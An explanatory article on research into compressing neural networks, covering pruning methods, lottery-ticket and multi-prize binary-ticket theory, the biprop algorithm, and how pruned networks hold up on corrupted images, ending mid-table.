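# Bhavya Kailkhura on network compression, lottery tickets and out-of-distribution robustness

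## Background: pruning, lottery tickets and tests on corrupted images

Compressing a neural network means shrinking it so that it needs less memory, energy and time to run. In 2021 Bhavya Kailkhura, a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, published two papers with colleagues on whether a compressed network can be both accurate and robust. Robust here means that the network stays accurate on inputs that differ from its training data.

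James Diffenderfer, then a postdoctoral researcher at the laboratory, and Kailkhura showed in *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) that deleting connections from a random network can leave an accurate one whose weights take one bit each. Brian Bartoldson, Shreya Chaganti and Jize Zhang joined them for a second paper, *A Winning Hand* (2021). Contrary to the published evidence of the time, *A Winning Hand* argued that the right kind of compression can preserve or even raise accuracy on corrupted images.

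LLNL's account of the first paper presented the work as part of Kailkhura's in-house project on trustworthy machine learning. National security applications were coming to rely on AI, so the laboratory wanted dependable models. It also wanted models that needed less computation, for uses such as monitoring oceans and cities with inexpensive sensors. Kailkhura added that training a single model can produce as much carbon as several cars do in their lifetimes. The carbon argument is a slightly awkward fit for compression, since a compressed network mainly saves computation when it is used, and some of the methods below multiply the computation needed for training.

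*A Winning Hand* opens with a motivating example, a Mars rover that fires a laser at its surroundings and analyses the resulting light for signs of microbial life. A network that reads those spectra on board has to run on a battery and handle spectra that environmental noise has shifted away from the training data. The paper's experiments use small photographs instead of spectra.

### Pruning, sparsity and binary weights

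A neural network computes its output by multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results, layer after layer. Training adjusts the weights. A dense network has all its connections in place. Pruning sets some of its weights to zero, which removes those connections. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 95% sparsity one weight in twenty remains. Binarizing a network instead reduces the number of bits used for each weight. An ordinary weight takes 32 bits, while a binary weight stores only its sign, in one bit, and shares a scale factor with the other weights in its layer.

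ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11.2 million weights in the version that Diffenderfer and Kailkhura used. At 32 bits each, they take up 44.8 megabytes. Pruning 95% of the weights reduces this by less than a factor of twenty, because the computer must also record where the remaining weights are. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) stored the gap from one remaining weight to the next. This took eight bits per weight in convolutional layers, which make up nearly all of ResNet-18. The sizes below assume the same eight bits and leave out the few scale factors.

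| Version of ResNet-18 | Weights left | Memory for weights | Memory for positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32-bit | 11.2 million | 44.8 MB | none | 44.8 MB |
| 95% sparse, 32-bit | 0.56 million | 2.24 MB | 0.56 MB | 2.8 MB |
| Unpruned, binary | 11.2 million | 1.4 MB | none | 1.4 MB |
| 95% sparse, binary | 0.56 million | 0.07 MB | 0.56 MB | 0.63 MB |

Binary weights alone save more space than heavy pruning alone. In the smallest version, the positions of the weights take up eight times as much space as the weights themselves.

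Memory matters because fetching a number takes far more energy than computing with it. Han and colleagues put one 32-bit read from a separate memory chip at 640 picojoules, compared with 5 for a read from memory on the processor and 0.9 for a floating-point addition. A network small enough to stay on the processor avoids the high-energy reads. A pruned network is not necessarily faster, however. Zhu and Gupta (2017) pointed out in *To prune, or not to prune* that using a sparse network efficiently takes purpose-built hardware, and Diffenderfer and colleagues concede that their own memory savings are theoretical without it.

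### Four ways to prune a network and train its weights

The four standard methods in *A Winning Hand* all remove the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that these matter least. Deleting many weights at once usually hurts accuracy, so the remaining weights need further training to recover it. The methods differ in when they prune and how they do this further training.

Much depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It normally starts high and drops in stages. In an example from *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020), a network trains for 182 epochs (passes through the data). The rate is 0.1 until epoch 91, 0.01 until epoch 136, and 0.001 after that.

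**Fine-tuning** is the oldest of the four methods. It trains the dense network to the end, prunes it, then trains the remaining weights a little longer at a low, fixed learning rate. Han and colleagues established the method in 2015. By repeating the pruning and retraining, they cut the AlexNet image classifier from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half the connections before accuracy fell. Diffenderfer and colleagues tested a simpler version that prunes once, after 160 epochs, and then fine-tunes for 40 epochs.

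**Gradual magnitude pruning** removes weights while the network is still training. Zhu and Gupta raise the sparsity from a starting value $s_i$ to a final value $s_f$ in many small prunings at regular intervals. Once a fraction $p$ of the pruning period has passed, the sparsity is

$$s(p) = s_f - (1 - p)^3\,(s_f - s_i)$$

The cube makes the early cuts large and the late ones small. With a target of 90%, sparsity reaches 79% halfway through. Zhu and Gupta reasoned that redundant connections are plentiful at first and scarce later. An InceptionV3 image classifier pruned this way had 78.0% accuracy at 50% sparsity and 74.6% at 87.5%, compared with 78.1% for the dense network.

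**Weight rewinding** came out of a more theoretical question, which was why pruned networks work well when researchers got worse results training the same sparse structure from scratch. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that the starting weights explained the difference. It hypothesized that a dense network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same initial weights, matches the dense network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

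Let the dense network start from random weights $\theta_0$ and reach its lowest validation loss at iteration $j$, with test accuracy $a$. Let $m$ be a mask of zeros and ones that deletes some weights, and suppose the subnetwork that starts from $m \odot \theta_0$ reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration $j'$, with test accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which $j' \le j$, $a' \ge a$ and $m$ has far fewer ones than the dense network has weights. Such a subnetwork is called a lottery ticket, and the hypothesis doesn't provide a way to find one. To do that, Frankle and Carbin had to train the dense network, prune its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$ and repeat.

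They also ran a control that kept each ticket's structure but drew new random weights. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, real tickets held the original accuracy until only about 3% of the weights remained. The redrawn ones began to fall short at 21%. Structure alone therefore did not explain the result. (The whole procedure was more delicate in deeper networks, where it worked at high learning rates only if training began with a gradual warm-up.)

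As a pruning method, weight rewinding usually resets the remaining weights to their values from a point early in training but after initialization. It also resets the learning-rate schedule to that point, and the sparse network then trains to the end before the next pruning.

**Learning-rate rewinding** (LRR), a simplification by Renda and colleagues, returns the learning rate to its high early values but keeps the trained weights. If the dense network trained for $T$ epochs and retraining lasts $t$ epochs, weight rewinding starts from the weights at epoch $T - t$, while LRR starts from those at epoch $T$. Both use the learning rates of the last $t$ epochs of the original schedule. Fine-tuning also starts from the weights at epoch $T$ but keeps the final, lowest rate throughout. Strictly speaking, LRR does not produce lottery tickets, since the weights never return to an early state, though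 Diffenderfer and colleagues count it among their "lottery ticket-style" methods.

Renda and colleagues found that both forms of rewinding beat fine-tuning on image classification and translation, and that LRR matched or beat weight rewinding throughout. Their recommended recipe removes 20% of the remaining weights per round and then retrains for the full original time. It shrank ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, about sixfold without losing accuracy. It also takes a lot of compute, because passing 95% sparsity requires fourteen of these full-length rounds. They measured accuracy only on new data of the same kind as the training data, as was usual in work on pruning.

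### Measuring robustness with corrupted images

Out-of-distribution robustness is accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data. Measuring it requires choosing how the inputs will differ. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Three are kinds of noise, four are blurs, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended both datasets only for testing and discouraged training on the corruptions.

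Their main score adds up a classifier's errors on one corruption across the five severities, divides by AlexNet's errors, and averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions. Their second score first subtracts the classifier's errors on clean images, because a classifier that does better on clean images tends to do better on corrupted ones too. Between AlexNet and the later ResNets, the main score improved a good deal, but the second hardly changed. *A Winning Hand* uses plain accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

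None of this measures resistance to adversarial attack, which much of the literature also calls "robustness". Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions $c$ that pay no attention to the classifier $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. Adversarial robustness is a worst case, over every small change $\delta$ that an attacker might tailor to the classifier:

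$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

A network can do well on one and badly on the other. Earlier studies of pruning under attack had reached contradictory results anyway.

### The evidence against compression, 2019 to 2021

Published results on corrupted images looked much more uniform, and they were unfavorable to compression. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with gradual magnitude pruning at sparsities from 30% to 90%, with 30 separate training runs at each level. Average accuracy on clean images barely changed at low sparsity, but fell from 76.68% to 72.60% at 90% sparsity, where accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes shifted significantly relative to overall accuracy. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers without pruning shifted only 119 classes, which suggested that networks tolerate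 coarser weights better than missing ones, though 8-bit weights are much less coarse than 1-bit weights.

The sparse networks then did worse on ImageNet-C. *A Winning Hand* reports that accuracy fell by as much as 40%, which is the relative drop for the worst corruption at the highest sparsity. Accuracy under that corruption, impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper speckle), fell from 42.23% to 25.29%, or 17 percentage points. At 70% sparsity, it fell by about 4 points.

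Hooker and colleagues give detailed results for twelve corruptions. At 90% sparsity, the pruned networks lost between 12 and 17 points on the three kinds of noise. They lost between 4 and 6 on the other nine corruptions, which include fog, blur and JPEG compression, compared with 4 on clean images. Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning amplifies sensitivity to corruption in general, but their evidence is strong only for noise and fairly weak for the other corruptions.

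Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, approached the matter from the other side and asked how much pruning a network can take. Their "prune potential" is the highest sparsity at which accuracy stays within half a percentage point of the dense network's. They computed it on clean images and then on each corruption at the middle severity. These are the averages when they removed individual weights by size:

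| Network | Training data | Prune potential, clean images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

On clean test images, VGG16 could be pruned to 98%, but this was well past the safe point for corrupted images. Noise was again the worst case. For ResNet-20, the potential under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise was close to zero, so almost any pruning did harm. Liebenwein and colleagues advised against any pruning where unexpected shifts in the data might occur.

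That advice is stronger than the table supports. On average, every network in it could still lose more than 60% of its weights and match the unpruned version on corrupted images, and WRN16-8 could lose over 95%. When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine of the corruptions to the training images, ResNet-20 recovered much of its prune potential on the corruptions they had held back. On some of those, however, it still tolerated far less pruning, and all the held-back corruptions belonged to the same four families as the ones in training.

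At the time, the usual way to make a classifier more robust was to make it larger, and these two studies seemed to confirm that smaller networks were less robust. Diffenderfer and colleagues blamed "inapt compression strategies", or starting networks that were too small. The first explanation fits the study by Hooker and colleagues, who tested only one way of pruning, but it fits *Lost in Pruning* less well. In that study, Liebenwein and colleagues kept the trained weights after each pruning and reran the full learning-rate schedule, which is essentially LRR, one of the methods that *A Winning Hand* recommends. Diffenderfer and colleagues explain that study's results by network size instead, noting that pruning did more harm in the smaller networks. ResNet-20 fits this explanation, but VGG16 fits it less easily, because it is far larger and its prune potential fell by almost as much.

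## Finding accurate binary networks inside random ones

A lottery ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense still needs training before it is accurate, whereas a strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that is accurate with its random weights unchanged. The only learning is in choosing which connections to delete. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura's paper is about strong tickets whose weights are also binary.

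### Strong tickets before 2021

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, introduced the edge-popup algorithm, which gives every weight in a random network a score. The network processes images using only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, say the top 30%. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, much as it would adjust the weights in ordinary training. It updates the scores of all the weights, including unselected ones, so a connection that drops out can "pop up" again later. In a random Wide ResNet-50, the algorithm found a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet with fewer weights.

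Edge-popup worked best when all the random weights in a layer had the same magnitude and differed only in sign. Such weights are already binary, so edge-popup had found accurate one-bit subnetworks in random networks before the multi-prize paper, although nobody had proved that they should exist.

For real-valued weights, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning alone can make a random network imitate any given target network, provided the random network is twice as deep as the target and much wider.

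### The three prizes and the existence proof

The Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis says that a random network with enough surplus weights contains several subnetworks that win three prizes:

1. They are about as accurate as a trained dense network.
2. They need no further training to get there.
3. They stay accurate with binary weights, or with binary weights and binary activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next).

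Diffenderfer and Kailkhura call such a subnetwork a multi-prize ticket, or MPT. Their theorem concerns fully connected networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero. Let the target network have depth $\ell$ and width $n$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a random binary network of depth $2\ell$ and width

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ell n^{3/2}}{\varepsilon} + \ell n \log\frac{\ell n}{\delta}\right)$$

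contains a subnetwork whose output stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target's on all inputs of bounded size.

The proof starts from a lemma about a single weight, which is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the target multiplies its input $x$ by 0.37, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the acceptable chance of failure $\delta$ is 0.01. The raw material is a layer of $k$ random units. Each unit receives $x$ through a weight of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, applies the ReLU function $\sigma$, and passes on the result through a weight of $+1$ or $-1$. If $s$ is the number of inputs that a target neuron uses, here 1, the lemma asks for

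$$k \ge \frac{16}{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}} + 16\log\frac{2}{\delta} = 160 + 84.8,$$

or 245 units. The largest multiple of 0.1 below 0.37 is 0.3, so the pruned layer should multiply $x$ by 0.3. To do this, keep three units in which both signs are positive and three in which both are negative, and delete everything else:

$$3\,\sigma(0.1x) - 3\,\sigma(-0.1x) = 0.3x$$

The positive units handle positive inputs and the negative units handle negative ones, because ReLU blocks the rest. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the error is at most 0.07. The lemma uses more units than necessary. A quarter of the random units have two positive signs and another quarter have two negative signs, so a layer of 245 should hold about 61 of each, when three of each are enough. A direct calculation shows that 34 units would keep the chance of failure below 1%.

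The rest of the proof repeats this construction for every weight, joins the results into neurons and layers, and splits the tolerance among them. Each layer of the target requires two layers of the random network, so the random network has depth $2\ell$.

The formal theorem is weaker than the informal bound above suggests. It requires a width of at least

$$ns\left\lceil \frac{32\,\ell\sqrt{ns}}{\varepsilon} + 16\log\frac{2ns\ell}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

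and the informal version leaves out $s$. If every neuron in the target uses all $n$ of its inputs, the width grows as $n^3$ instead of $n^{3/2}$. The constants are large as well. For a three-layer target with 100 neurons per layer and ten inputs per neuron, the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before give about 30 million units per layer. The theorem establishes that binary tickets exist in principle, but it can't explain why Diffenderfer and Kailkhura found them in networks of ordinary size.

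Binary networks need more units largely because all their weights have the same size. A few dozen random real numbers have billions of different subset sums, and one of them is probably very close to 0.37. Weights of $\pm 0.1$ can only add up to multiples of 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.01 would require smaller weights and 74 surviving units instead of six.

Sreenivasan, Rajput and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks*, got around this by using extra depth. They first round the target's weights to a limited number of digits, then build up the resulting whole numbers over several layers instead of counting them out in one. The random network then needs a depth of $\Theta(\ell\log(n\ell/\varepsilon))$ and a width of only $\Theta(n\log^2(n\ell/\varepsilon\delta))$, an exponential improvement in the dependence on $\varepsilon$. All the weights are $\pm 1$ except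 in the last layer, which has a scale factor. (The published version has the slightly more modest title *Finding Nearly Everything within Random Binary Networks* (2022).)

Sreenivasan and colleagues also proved that pruning a random two-layer binary network can produce functions that an unpruned binary network of the same width cannot, whatever its signs. Pruning adds zero as a third possible value for each connection. This may partly explain why pruning did well where conventional training of binary networks had often lost accuracy.

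### How biprop finds a ticket

Neither proof helps anyone to find a ticket, since both construct the mask from a target network that is already known. Biprop, short for "binarize-prune optimizer", works from training data instead. Each layer has random weights $W$, scores $S$ and a mask $M$ of zeros and ones. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw $W$ and $S$ at random, and set every entry of $M$ to one.
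2. Record the signs of the weights, $B = \text{sign}(W)$. These never change.
3. Set the layer's scale factor to the average size of the remaining weights, $\alpha = \|M \odot W\|_1 / \|M\|_1$.
4. Run training images through the network with weights $\alpha(M \odot B)$, and use the resulting loss to update the scores.
5. Rank the scores by absolute value and set the mask to zero for the lowest $P$ percent in the layer.
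6. Recompute $\alpha$ for the new mask and return to step 4.

For a fixed mask, this choice of $B$ and $\alpha$ brings the binary weights as close as possible to the original random ones in squared error. Step 4 is harder to justify. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Biprop, like edge-popup, uses a "straight-through" estimate, which treats the mask as if it moved one-for-one with the score. For the connection from unit $p$ to unit $q$,

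$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{pq}} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial U_q}\;\alpha\,B_{pq}\,z_p,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $U_q$ is the sum arriving at unit $q$, and $z_p$ is the value that unit $p$ sends.

Suppose a layer has four weights leading to one output, and $P$ is 50. The target output is $-0.2$, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.25.

| Weight | Input | Old score | In use before | Gradient | New score | In use after |
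|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | yes | 0.4 | 0.50 | yes |
| −0.2 | 2 | 0.35 | no | −0.8 | 0.55 | yes |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | yes | 0.4 | 0.40 | no |
| −0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | no | −0.4 | 0.30 | no |

At first the mask keeps 0.5 and 0.3. The scale factor is their average magnitude, 0.4, and the output is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. This is too high by 1, so $\partial L/\partial U$ is 1. The update lowers the scores of the two positive weights and raises those of the two negative ones. The score of −0.2 rises most because its input is larger, and −0.2 replaces 0.3 in the mask. The new scale factor is 0.35 and the new output is $0.35 - 0.35 \times 2 = -0.35$, which reduces the loss from 0.5 to about 0.01. The largest weight, −0.8, remains pruned, whereas a method that prunes by size would have kept it.

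Binary activations require one more approximation. The sign function that produces them is flat except for a jump at zero, so biprop uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. That slope is $2(1-|x|)$ when $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$, and zero elsewhere.

With binary weights and ordinary activations, biprop is very close to its predecessor, edge-popup. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura acknowledge that if the random weights start out binary, biprop reduces to edge-popup with proper scaling. They report that biprop was more accurate on CIFAR-10, but Diffenderfer and colleagues did not find this advantage in the second paper, where they pruned 80% of a ResNet-18 with each algorithm. Edge-popup reached 94.4% accuracy and biprop 94.1% when the share of pruned weights could vary between layers, and both reached 93.7% when it could not.

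### Accuracy and what it is compared with

In small image classifiers with two to eight convolutional layers, the tickets' accuracy came closer to that of the trained dense network as the random network got deeper or wider. With eight layers, a binary-weight ticket matched the dense network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 20% of the weights. However, the dense networks trained for 100 epochs, while biprop ran for 250.

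The main results come from larger networks. Two columns in this table concern BatchNorm, a standard component that rescales and shifts the activations, usually by amounts the network learns.

| Task | Ticket | Accuracy, BatchNorm not learned | Accuracy, BatchNorm learned | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, binary weights | ResNet-18, 80% sparse | 94.66% | 94.8% | ResNet-18, 93.02% |
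| ImageNet, binary weights | Wide ResNet-50, 80% sparse | 72.67% | 74.03% | ResNet-34, 73.27% |
| CIFAR-10, binary weights and activations | VGG-Small, 75% sparse | 88.52% | 91.9% | VGG-Small, 93.6% |
| ImageNet, binary weights and activations | Wide ResNet-34, 60% sparse | 45.06% | 52.07% | ResNet-34, 73.27% |

With only the weights binarized, these results were better than the trained binary networks in the paper's comparison. With binary activations as well, the CIFAR-10 ticket, found in a VGG-Small a quarter wider than usual, was slightly more accurate than its best rival, which reached 91.7%. The ImageNet ticket was 21 points behind the dense network and 11 behind IR-Net, a trained binary network that reached 62.9%.

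The claim to have beaten dense networks depends on the choice of dense network. On CIFAR-10, the 93.02% baseline for ResNet-18 was low. In *A Winning Hand*, the same laboratory's dense ResNet-18 reached 95.1%, about a point above the biprop networks. Those biprop networks used different training settings and did not learn BatchNorm parameters, but even the original 94.8% is below 95.1%. Biprop did not beat this stronger baseline, but coming within about a point of it with a fifth of the weights, at one bit each, is still a very good result.

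On ImageNet, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura compare a ticket found in a Wide ResNet-50 with a dense ResNet-34. The ticket has 13.7 million weights and the ResNet-34 has 21.8 million, but the Wide ResNet-50 had about 68 million before pruning. They do not compare the ticket with a dense Wide ResNet-50, which would be the natural test of the first prize.

Gorbett and Whitley's *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023) allows a rough version of that test on an ordinary ResNet-50. They ran biprop at 70% sparsity and got 67.76% accuracy on ImageNet, while the dense ResNet-50 in Hooker and colleagues' study reached 76.68%. The training set-ups differed, but a nine-point gap is too large for that alone to explain, so the first prize looks doubtful on ImageNet at this network size.

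The second prize, accuracy without training, depends partly on what counts as training. Biprop never changes a weight, but it runs gradient descent on the scores, with one score for every weight in the full network. This took 250 epochs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 600 for VGG-Small. Training the dense ResNet-18 in *A Winning Hand* took 160. It would be fair to describe biprop as "training the mask", and Diffenderfer told LLNL that they had found "a completely new way to train neural networks".

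The headline figures also depend on BatchNorm parameters learned by ordinary gradient descent. Learning them hardly matters for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but it adds 1.4 points on ImageNet with binary weights and 7 points with binary activations. Without it, the ImageNet ticket is less accurate than even the smaller dense ResNet-34.

### Size and speed

LLNL's news item described the subnetworks as about 32 times smaller and up to 58 times faster than traditional networks, with no loss of accuracy. The factor of 32 reflects only the reduction in bits per weight, but it is roughly right for the ResNet-18 ticket. Storing a one-bit mask over the full network and a sign for each remaining weight takes about 1.7 megabytes, 27 times less than the dense network.

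The speed claim has much less support. In Diffenderfer and Kailkhura's table, binary weights reduce computation by about a factor of two. Larger savings also require binary activations, which let a processor replace multiplications with simple operations on bits. But the networks with binary activations lost 21 points on ImageNet, so the laboratory's size, speed and accuracy claims do not all hold for the same network.

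In practice there was no speed-up at all. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Multi-Prize Lottery Tickets*, whose team included Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, reported that the original implementation brought no speed benefit in training or in use. It also lost accuracy when the share of pruned weights was badly chosen. They proposed four changes:

- A transformation of the scores that makes large scores move faster. This improved accuracy when biprop pruned less than half the weights and made little difference above that.
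- A short period of ordinary fine-tuning with the mask fixed. This helped slightly, at the price of the second prize.
- A fixed cut-off for the scores, which avoids sorting them at every step. An epoch on ResNet-18 took 21.5 seconds instead of 24.3.
- Removal of convolution kernels (small blocks of nine weights) in which every weight is zero.

Only the last change speeds up the finished network. At 95% sparsity, 67% of the kernels were empty, and skipping them reduced the number of operations by a factor of 3.0. The factor was 2.3 at 90% sparsity and 1.4 at 70%. Cheng and colleagues give no measured running times for these reductions. Deleting weights at random would empty about 63% of the kernels at 95% sparsity, so chance would account for most of the empty ones.

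### Smaller starting networks and the debate about training

Another drawback of strong tickets is that the random network usually has to be large. Gorbett and Whitley tried to get higher accuracy from a smaller one by recycling weights. Every ten epochs, their method overwrites the lowest-scoring fifth of a layer's weights with the values of the highest-scoring fifth. A four-layer network at half the usual width reached 86.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.66% for a dense network at full width. On ImageNet, recycling raised the accuracy of biprop's ResNet-50 from 67.76% to 69.85%, still well short of a dense one. The weights no longer keep their original random values, although every value still comes from the original draw.

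Gorbett and Whitley also found that repeated searches under nearly identical conditions produced very different masks. This supports the hypothesis's claim that there are "several" subnetworks. It is also relevant to an argument on AI forums in which writers cited the multi-prize paper. Some of them thought that training a large network mainly reinforces a subnetwork that was good from the start, and that a larger network would therefore do better because it begins with more candidates.

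One commenter objected that the evidence came from two different kinds of ticket. Frankle and Carbin found theirs by training a network and rewinding its weights, which gives a subnetwork that is easy to train but not yet accurate. Multi-prize tickets are accurate before any weights are trained, and researchers find them without rewinding a trained network. The objection seems right, because if a random network contains many good subnetworks, finding one at the start is weak evidence that training ends up at the same one. A more direct test would be to take the mask from a trained network, restore the original random weights, and check whether the resulting subnetwork is already accurate.

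### Strong tickets in 2025 and 2026

In *Quantization vs Pruning*, Kumar and Natale (2025) proved that when the target and random networks both have weights with a fixed number of bits, pruning the random network can reproduce the target exactly. Earlier theorems showed only that pruning could approximate it. The required width is proportional to the target's width times the number of bits, and they showed that this is essentially optimal for two-layer networks.

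Their guarantee still allowed a fairly high chance of failure, which shrank only polynomially as the number of bits grew. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, made that chance shrink exponentially and covered exact and approximate imitation with one theorem. In both papers, a more precisely specified target requires random weights with more bits, so Sreenivasan and colleagues' bound is still the relevant one for strictly one-bit weights. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the existence theory to attention, the central component of language models.

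Finding the tickets remains the harder problem. In the experiments of *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), edge-popup was noticeably less accurate on average than ordinary training in every case, including toy problems such as separating two crescents of points. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and modifies edge-popup to extract them reliably. The search takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

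## Compressed networks on corrupted images, alone and in ensembles

Biprop's results on clean images don't show how such a small network handles noise, blur or fog. Diffenderfer and colleagues studied this in *A Winning Hand*. They call a compact, accurate and robust deep neural network a CARD. Their CARD hypothesis is that if a dense network has enough surplus weights, a suitable compression scheme can produce a compact network that roughly matches or exceeds the accuracy and robustness of the same network trained without compression.

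The words "enough" and "suitable" make the hypothesis hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on the wrong method or too small a starting network. The hypothesis becomes informative only with evidence about which methods work and at what network sizes.

### Six pruning methods compared

Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned five VGG-style and ResNet-style image classifiers of different sizes to 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity. They used six methods: fine-tuning, gradual magnitude pruning, weight rewinding, learning-rate rewinding (LRR), edge-popup and biprop. They ran every combination five times, producing 750 compressed networks, and compared these with five dense runs of each classifier. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C.

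Fine-tuning and gradual pruning reduced accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity, as Hooker and colleagues had found. The two rewinding methods modestly improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Edge-popup and biprop made the VGG-style networks much more robust, even where clean accuracy fell slightly below the dense network's. At high sparsity, these two methods did better when the starting network was larger. Binary weights do not seem to explain the gains, since edge-popup with 32-bit random weights also beat the dense baseline at some sparsities.

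CIFAR-10-C covers only some spatial frequencies. (Speckle is a high-frequency change to an image, and a gradual shift in brightness is a low-frequency one.) To test the others, Diffenderfer and colleagues added striped patterns to the test images, one frequency at a time:

$$X_{i,j} = X + r\,\varepsilon\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ is an image, $U_{i,j}$ is a pattern of stripes whose spacing and direction depend on $i$ and $j$, $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and $\varepsilon$ is the pattern's strength, set to 3, 4 or 6. The error rate for each pattern becomes one pixel of a "Fourier heatmap", with low frequencies at the centre and high ones at the edges.

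These heatmaps are for Conv8, a VGG-style network with eight convolutional layers, at 80% sparsity. Edge-popup and biprop lowered the error rate at nearly every frequency, by as much as 50 percentage points at some. Rewinding lowered it a little over much of the range. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by up to 10 points at some frequencies.

Part of the 50-point gain may come from differences in training. The dense Conv8 trained for 100 epochs with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). Edge-popup and biprop used stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, with weight decay, for 250 epochs. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned networks also trained with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, for 200 epochs, and still lost robustness.

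### The size of the effect in ResNet-18

ResNet-18 allows a fairer comparison, because its dense version used the same optimizer and weight decay as the pruned ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues also trained it with AugMix, a form of data augmentation that applies random alterations to each training image and blends the results with the original. AugMix leaves out alterations that overlap with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. These are the results at 95% sparsity:

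| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Clean, with AugMix | Corrupted, with AugMix | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1% | 73.7% | 95.5% | 89.2% | 358 Mbit |
| Fine-tuning | 93.4% | 68.0% | 93.8% | 85.4% | 17.9 Mbit |
| Gradual pruning | 93.9% | 73.0% | 94.6% | 87.2% | 17.9 Mbit |
| Weight rewinding | 95.1% | 74.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% | 17.9 Mbit |
| LRR | 95.7% | 75.6% | 96.1% | 89.6% | 17.9 Mbit |
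| Biprop, share varies by layer | 93.8% | 73.8% | 94.2% | 87.5% | 0.56 Mbit |
| Biprop, same share in every layer | 92.1% | 73.4% | 92.5% | 84.7% | 0.56 Mbit |

(Diffenderfer and colleagues label the two versions of biprop inconsistently. The labels here follow their detailed tables for each corruption, which fit their description of the results. On that reading, the 94.1% clean accuracy that biprop reached at 80% sparsity belongs to the version that prunes the same share of every layer.)

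LRR satisfies the hypothesis, with a gain of 1.9 points on corrupted images without augmentation. With AugMix the gain shrinks to 0.4 points, which is too small to be strong evidence, since Diffenderfer and colleagues report 90.1% for the same configuration elsewhere in the paper. AugMix raised the dense network's score by 15.5 points, far more than any pruning method did.

Without augmentation, the biprop networks were as robust as the dense network but had somewhat lower clean accuracy. With AugMix, their robustness was 1.7 to 4.5 points below the dense network's. They are still very robust for their size, but the 0.56 Mbit figure for that size counts only the signs of the weights. Including the weights' positions brings it to about 5 Mbit.

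Results from other architectures support the condition about surplus weights. With AugMix and 95% sparsity, the better version of biprop was less robust than the dense network by 3.1 points in a ResNeXt-29 (4.8 million weights), 1.7 in ResNet-18, 1.3 in a ResNet-50 (23.5 million) and 0.7 in a double-width ResNet-18 (44.7 million). LRR was more robust than the dense network in all four, by 0.4 to 1.5 points.

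Averages over 15 corruptions can also hide large differences. For the ResNet-18 networks without augmentation, the mean scores for each family of corruption were:

| Network | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
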